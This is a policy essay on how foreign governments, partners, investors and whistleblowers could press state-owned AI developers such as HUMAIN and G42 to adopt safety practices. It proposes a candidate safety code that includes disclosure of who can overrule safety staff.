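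The stock listing mattered more once the scheme became public. Petrobras's auditor refused to approve its accounts, which delayed them for months and threatened the company's ability to borrow. In April 2015 Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais, then about $2 billion, for the overpayments. It later agreed to pay $2.95 billion to American investors who sued it, and $853 million to settle with American and Brazilian authorities. Brazil also passed a law in 2016 that kept ministers and party leaders off the boards of state companies.

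A HUMAIN listing might work the same way. If managers wanted to hide a safety problem, the listing would make it much more expensive once someone else found it, but would be unlikely to reveal it.

### Contracts with suppliers and partners

Companies that work with a state-owned developer can write safety terms into their contracts. They can make these terms enforceable, even against a company close to a government, by having disputes arbitrated abroad. G42's agreement with Microsoft provides for arbitration in London, where arbitrators don't depend on Abu Dhabi, and courts in most countries will enforce their decisions.

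HUMAIN has many partners that could ask for similar terms, including Nvidia, Amazon, Cisco and xAI. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is a newer partner. It agreed in July 2026 to build models with HUMAIN and use HUMAIN's data centres, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Cohere has published a safety framework and signed the EU's code of practice. It could insist that the joint models meet the same standards, though neither company has said publicly that they must.

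A supplier such as Microsoft can, within minutes, cut off a customer that breaks the rules if it runs the model in its own data centre, but it can only sue if it has handed over the model's weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the deal with G42 might eventually include transferring weights, and that nobody could yet encrypt them while a model was running. One idea was to keep them in a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted entry.

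Partners also have money at stake. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, ten times what it paid for its G42 shares. It would have to think hard before penalising G42, whose chairman is one of the country's most powerful officials. And because the contracts are private, outsiders wouldn't know if Microsoft chose to ignore a violation.

### Employees who speak out

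An engineer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi who sees a developer skip a safety test has few safe ways to report it. Saudi Arabia passed a law in 2024 to protect people who report serious crimes, but releasing a poorly tested model is not obviously a crime there.

Foreign governments can offer their own channels for whistleblowers. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted service for anonymously reporting violations of the AI Act. An engineer at TII could use it to report a problem with a model that TII offers in Europe. EU law also bars employers from retaliating against people who report such violations, but a European court can't do much for an engineer whom Abu Dhabi fires and deports.

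If HUMAIN listed in New York, its staff could also take information to the American securities regulator. The regulator pays people between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Foreigners working abroad can qualify, but HUMAIN's engineers would still risk their jobs. An American appeals court ruled in 2014, in a case about Siemens's business in China, that the law's protection against retaliation didn't cover an employee outside the United States.

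Staff can also leave, which may be their strongest form of pressure. The Gulf developers recruit many researchers from abroad who could work elsewhere. A developer that ignored its safety team would have to pay more to attract good people, but only if it became known that staff were leaving for that reason.

### Agreements between governments

Governments can raise safety directly with the states that own developers. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed a declaration that acknowledged the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm but created no duties.

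Government safety institutes could do more, because they have the staff and equipment to test models. The American and British institutes have agreements to test some private developers' models before release. No state-owned developer in the Gulf, Russia or China appears to have a public agreement like this with a foreign institute. None of those governments was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, which nine other countries and the EU launched in November 2024.

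Existing agreements are mostly about security. When the United States and the UAE announced their AI partnership in May 2025, the UAE promised to do more to prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, and G42 presents its plan for tracking chips as a model for the group.

An institute can test a model with public weights without an agreement. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. It found that software agents based on one DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading American models. CAISI could also evaluate Falcon or Jais. Foreign customers would take its results more seriously than a university's, although people in the Gulf might suspect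 the American government of promoting American products.

### Would pressure drive the owners to China?

Some people object that strict conditions will make governments buy Chinese technology or build their own. Alvarez & Marsal, for example, warn that other countries will fill the gap if American technology doesn't. Huawei's cloud business began offering AI models in Saudi Arabia and the UAE in April 2026, and the company has announced a cluster of 500,000 AI chips for late 2026.

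Evidence from China's state-owned developers supports the objection. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but in 2024 China Telecom announced that it had trained a trillion-parameter TeleChat model entirely on Chinese chips. Russia's Sber has been under full American sanctions since 2022 and still trains GigaChat. A government that has already cut off a developer has nothing left to withhold, so it can't bargain for safety tests.

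The United States has partly reversed its policy on selling advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review. In principle, this lets the government attach conditions to individual sales again.

The usual reply is that very few countries can build AI alone. Singh and Sengupta make this case in a paper on self-reliance: Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, note that American firms design most advanced AI chips, while factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. They also model how open to foreign partners a government should be. In their model the benefits of openness grow more and more slowly, while its risks grow in proportion to it. The best level of openness, O, works out as

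O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

In this model, α is how much the government values self-reliance, g is the size of the benefits, k is how quickly they level off, p is the penalty for each extra unit of dependence, and λ is how much the government minds that penalty. Conditions from abroad raise p. Suppose the first term is 1 and 1/k is 0.2, so O is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the conditions raise p by 25%, O falls to 0.6, which means the government pulls back but doesn't cut its ties. These numbers are illustrative, and the model doesn't distinguish American partners from Chinese ones.

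G42's behaviour is evidence that outsiders can influence a state-owned developer through its need for American chips. When it had to choose between Huawei and American chips, it chose the American chips, and it is now considering giving up majority ownership to keep them. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of Gulf technology, told Fortune that both G42 and HUMAIN "want to stay within the American AI ecosystem". HUMAIN also needs foreign capital, and both companies need foreign engineers.

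A modest safety condition would add little to what these companies already accept. If a GB300 chip costs about $40,000, 35,000 of them cost $1.4 billion. The most basic outside audit of a frontier model costs up to $600,000, or 0.04% of the price of the chips. HUMAIN seems unlikely to switch to Huawei to save this amount. The owner might object much more to letting foreigners see its test results than to the price, but KAUST and G42 have already accepted foreign supervision of their data centres.

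The United States will have less leverage over its Gulf customers if Chinese chips catch up with American ones. It would then have to offer better terms to keep those customers, and safety conditions might be among the first things it gave up.

### Influence in the other direction

The governments that own these developers can also put pressure on outsiders. Their funds help finance OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes those companies less likely to criticise those governments. The American rule of July 2026 cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as a sign of close ties between the two countries.

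In the rule, the US government also promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. No public evidence shows that the payment influenced the rule. But the president's family does business with an Abu Dhabi company, which matters to anyone relying on the US government to impose conditions on Abu Dhabi.

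HUMAIN has begun to set conditions of its own. Amin says its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. A young AI company that took the money would depend on HUMAIN for capital and computing power, so it would have good reason not to voice any doubts about HUMAIN's safety practices.

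## What would a safety code for state-owned developers need?

A government that wanted to make chip sales depend on safety would need a standard to write into the licence, and nobody has written one for state-owned AI developers. The closest is a voluntary code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on in October 2023 after talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The code applies to any organisation that develops advanced AI, whoever owns it.

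### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models for risks, sharing information about incidents and protecting models from theft. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system based on these actions, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. It works like this:

1. An organisation answers a questionnaire and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
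2. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied links that open.
3. The OECD publishes the whole report and adds the organisation to a public list.
4. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report, but someone outside the OECD would have to discover the contradiction.

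By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 since October. The reporting organisations include Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. No Chinese developer has reported, nor have TII, G42, MBZUAI, HUMAIN or Sber. Among the organisations that have, the French state owns RATP, which runs public transport in Paris and is not known for training large models. Japan's government owns about a third of NTT, a telecoms company that does train them.

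More than 50 organisations had promised reports when the new version of the questionnaire came out in May, according to the OECD (2026). They included Amazon, Mistral and CEA, a French state research body. None of the three had filed a report under the new version by the end of November.

HUMAIN is probably eligible to report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations qualify if their country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an alliance of governments hosted by the OECD, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* does not list the UAE as a member, so it is less clear whether G42 and TII qualify.

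Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations rarely distinguished practices they already followed from those they planned. They described safety tests but seldom gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked. G42's transparency report has the same weaknesses, although G42 wrote it for a different purpose.

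The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has better questions about control. A developer must describe who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence and approvals they need, and who is ultimately accountable for risk decisions. But the developer can answer by naming a committee. The list of bodies that might oversee risk ranges from the board of directors to an independent advisory body, but has no box for an owner or a ministry. HUMAIN could therefore complete this part without mentioning PIF.

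The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, supports the Hiroshima process but wants the G7 to turn its principles into law (CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*). That would help with private developers in G7 countries, but much less in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, where the government that owns the developer also writes the law.

### Proposals for showing who controls a release

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want AI developers to publish a "governance map". The map would identify who can stop a training run or a release, who can override that person, and which body must hear about the override. They would accept an answer only if it contained:

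- a named person;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has.

A developer could publish such a map on its own, without revealing anything about its models' capabilities. The proposal is two months old, though, and its support comes from historical analogies rather than a trial. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

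For a state-owned developer, the map would have to extend beyond the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who does not report to the chief executive, but a minister above the chief executive might order a model's release. They suggest that legislatures attach the questions to government budgets. France's parliament could do that, but no elected parliament controls AI spending in Saudi Arabia or Abu Dhabi.

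Some of the historical examples do involve states. Under Sweden's constitution of 1809, a decision by the king was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister then had to answer for it. In Britain, a jury of goldsmiths tests the coins that the Royal Mint makes, a practice that goes back to at least 1282. The goldsmiths have an easier job than an AI auditor, because everyone agrees how much a coin should weigh.

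*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers volunteer for checks by a government-authorised private body in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would add little for a state-owned developer that may already have sovereign immunity. In Abu Dhabi, the government would also be authorising the inspectors of its own developer. But Ball's case for overseeing organisations instead of individual models still applies, because developers update their models almost weekly.

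Other proposals would change who owns the developer. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would run the only laboratory allowed to build the most advanced AI. Some researchers have suggested Intelsat, a satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964, as a model for joint ownership. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and from 1973 no member could cast more than 40%.

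Rival governments would have more reason to watch each other than HUMAIN's two Saudi state shareholders do. But because they would all have invested in the project, they might agree to overlook a problem that would delay it. Outsiders would need to know the voting rules as well as who is in charge.

### A candidate code

The code below is an inference from how earlier codes worked and failed. No organisation has adopted it or tried its seven items together.

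| Item | Minimum requirement | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership chain | Name every entity and person between the developer and the officials who finally control it, with the size of each stake and any special rights | EITI rules on state shares and politically exposed persons |
| Power to overrule safety staff | Name everyone who can order or stop a release, including officials outside the developer | Sweden's rule that a minister sign the king's decisions |
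| Independent regulator | Ensure that the people who inspect the developer do not report to anyone who runs or finances it | The break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission |
| Safety framework with dated results | Publish danger thresholds and the result and date of each test before releasing a model | Shanghai AI Laboratory's published tests |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents to an outside body by a fixed deadline, and publish a summary | The EU's AI Act |
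| External validation | Let a body that neither the owner nor the developer controls inspect records and interview staff | EITI validation; EU visits to Pakistan's aviation regulator |
| Consequence for failure | State in advance who will suspend the developer, when, and what it will lose | The EU's list of banned airlines |

The state that owns the developer would have to sign the code too. HUMAIN can't promise that its regulator will be independent, because the Saudi government decides that. The state should also sign for every AI developer it controls. Otherwise, it could move a risky project from a developer covered by the code to one that isn't.

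In an absolute monarchy, even the state that owns the developer may be unable to provide an independent regulator, since every official ultimately answers to the ruler. The code could instead accept inspection by a foreign regulator, provided the developer gave it real access. A government that refused to allow this would not meet the requirement.

The code also needs a clear rule about which models it covers. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so most state-owned developers can claim to be exempt. The code could instead cover every general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That would include MBZUAI's largest K2-Horizon model. Someone would have to review the figure every year, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

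Finally, the code should not copy the Santiago Principles' exemption for anything that conflicts with domestic law. If a secrecy law prevents an owner from meeting a requirement, the public record should list the requirement as unmet and name the law.

### One item in full: who can overrule safety staff?

The item on overruling safety staff needs the most careful drafting, because the person with the real power may hold no position at the developer. The wording could be:

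*Before it releases a model, the developer will publish:*

1. *the name and post of the person who decides on the release, and of everyone who can overrule that person, including officials of the owner;*
2. *the date on which each of them received this power, and the document that grants it;*
3. *the number of releases in the past 12 months to which safety staff objected, the number that changed as a result, and the name of the person who overruled each remaining objection;*
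4. *the date on which someone last used or tested the power to stop a release, or a statement that nobody has.*

*The developer may withhold the reasons for a decision on security grounds for a stated period, but not the fact that someone made it. Staff will not act on an owner's instruction to release a model unless an official has signed it.*

The four clauses follow Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for a good answer. The last sentence adapts Sweden's rule, so that a minister who wanted to overrule the safety team would have to leave a record.

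| Clause | Evidence that would satisfy it | How an owner could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Appointment letters and minutes, confirmed by private interviews with staff | Name a manager and leave out the official who gives orders by telephone |
| Dates and documents | The signed document and all later amendments | Publish a decree but keep an amendment secret |
| Objections | A log that safety staff send to the validator before each release | Discourage objections, so that the number stays at zero |
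| Power to stop | A test on a release that the validator chose | Stop a minor model that nobody wanted to release |

Suppose a developer reported that its safety staff had objected to three of the 12 models it released in a year. The developer changed one release in response, and an official overruled the other two objections. Outsiders would know whom to ask about those two, although the numbers would not prove that the official was wrong. If the developer reported no objections, outsiders could not tell whether every release was safe or the staff were afraid to speak.

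A validator could check for hidden overrides by reading all the records for a random sample of releases. If the developer had hidden overrides in two of the 12 releases, a sample of four would include at least one of those two 58% of the time. Even then, the records might not reveal the override, because the official might have left nothing in writing. The validator would also have to interview staff in private, with the access of at least a moderate-level (AAL-2) audit.

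G42 has already met part of the first clause by naming the four employees who oversee its framework. To meet the rest, it would have to disclose whether its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, can order a release that those four oppose. If he can, the disclosure would not reduce his power, but foreign customers would know that the employees' approval is not final.

### Objections

**A code could make unsafe developers look respectable.** The Santiago Principles did this for Libya's fund. The best protection is to grant full membership only after a developer passes an outside check. Developers that had only signed would be called "applicants", and the convener would publish the requirements each one had not met next to its name. Friendly newspapers would probably still report signing as a seal of approval, as they did with PIF's perfect score, but outsiders could point to the list to correct them.

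**Owners will use national security as an excuse to withhold information.** Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed test result might help someone build a weapon. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a sensible limit: "Classification applies to the content, never to the existence of the record." An owner could keep the details of a biological test secret but would have to publish its date, the version of the model and whether the result was below the threshold. A validator could then ask to see the evidence in a secure room. This would not work for a military model whose existence is secret, and a voluntary code probably can't cover such a model.

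The worst developers may also refuse to join. Sber, for example, has little to gain from a Western code while it remains under sanctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise expect their own proposal to bind only willing companies until governments pass laws. But the convener could use public information to score non-members on the same seven items, as the makers of disclosure indices do. Customers would then have a reason to ask why a developer had published nothing. Developers can game scores, so the convener should publish the answer for each item instead of a single total.

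Some owners will call the code foreign interference. Azerbaijan and Burkina Faso both accused the EITI of exceeding its purpose when they left. A code that Washington or Brussels wrote alone would invite the same accusation, so the owners should help write it and supply some of the inspectors, though never for their own developers. Abu Dhabi's nuclear company already accepts reviewers from foreign operators. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, let each other's inspectors visit missile sites under a treaty they signed in 1987. But they negotiated as equals and each gained the right to inspect the other, so Gulf owners might reasonably ask for some access to American developers in return.

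Critics could call it unfair to single out state ownership, because private developers have broken safety promises too. The items on test results, incidents, validation and consequences should therefore apply to every developer. The item on who can overrule safety staff should too, because a founder with most of the votes can overrule them as easily as a minister can. Only the rule on independent regulators and parts of the ownership item deal with problems specific to governments. They could form an annex for any developer that a government controls, including an American one if the US government ever took control of it.

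### Who could convene it?

The OECD is the obvious candidate, because it already has a questionnaire, a website and experience of reporting on state enterprises. It also has links to the main Gulf owners. Saudi Arabia belongs to GPAI. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the UAE as a member of the Hiroshima Process's Friends Group, a looser set of supporting governments. The group had grown to 66 members by March 2026, when the OECD and the World Bank helped host its meeting in Tokyo, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

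Russia and China belong to neither group. The United Nations includes both countries, but a code that needed their agreement would probably be weaker. It may be better to start with the Gulf developers, which depend more on foreign suppliers, and let others join later.

The OECD should not do the validation itself. It has chosen not to verify the Hiroshima reports, and its members include governments that compete with the Gulf in AI. Conflicts of interest could also easily arise. For example, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which leads Saudi Arabia's GPAI membership, originally developed ALLaM.

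A separate body could follow the design that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for judging companies' answers. It would have five to seven members on fixed terms, with no seat for any organisation under review. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its money, so it would need at least five contributors. It would close after two years if nobody took part. The body Rosenbacke and colleagues describe would only read documents, so the code's validators would need more staff and access than it would.

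Outside audits would cost little by the standards of AI. Basic audits of seven state-owned developers, at up to $600,000 each, would cost up to $4.2 million in total. Moderate audits, which could examine decisions inside a developer, would cost at least $7 million. Membership fees like those that fund the Santiago Principles' forum would cover only a fraction of either amount, so foreign customers, foundations and governments without a stake in the developers would have to contribute.

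### Why might the owners agree?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE like to be seen as leaders in AI governance. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presented GPAI membership as part of the kingdom's efforts to shape global rules. Arab News also reported that the UAE's AI minister called his country's joining the Friends Group a "momentous stride towards progress". But neither government had to open a developer's records to join, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors.

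State-owned developers would have a stronger reason to accept the check if passing it got them something they wanted, such as chips, foreign customers or, for HUMAIN, an easier listing in New York. One respected check could also save them from answering separate questions from every supplier and buyer. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large customers count good Hiroshima reports in an organisation's favour when choosing suppliers. Governments and customers could do the same for developers that passed this check.

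The code itself should state the reward for complying, which the Santiago Principles do not. For example, a supplier government could promise to decide chip applications from validated developers within 30 days, and to suspend this faster process for any developer that lost its validation. The United States would have to make that promise for chips, though it has shown little interest in safety conditions so far.
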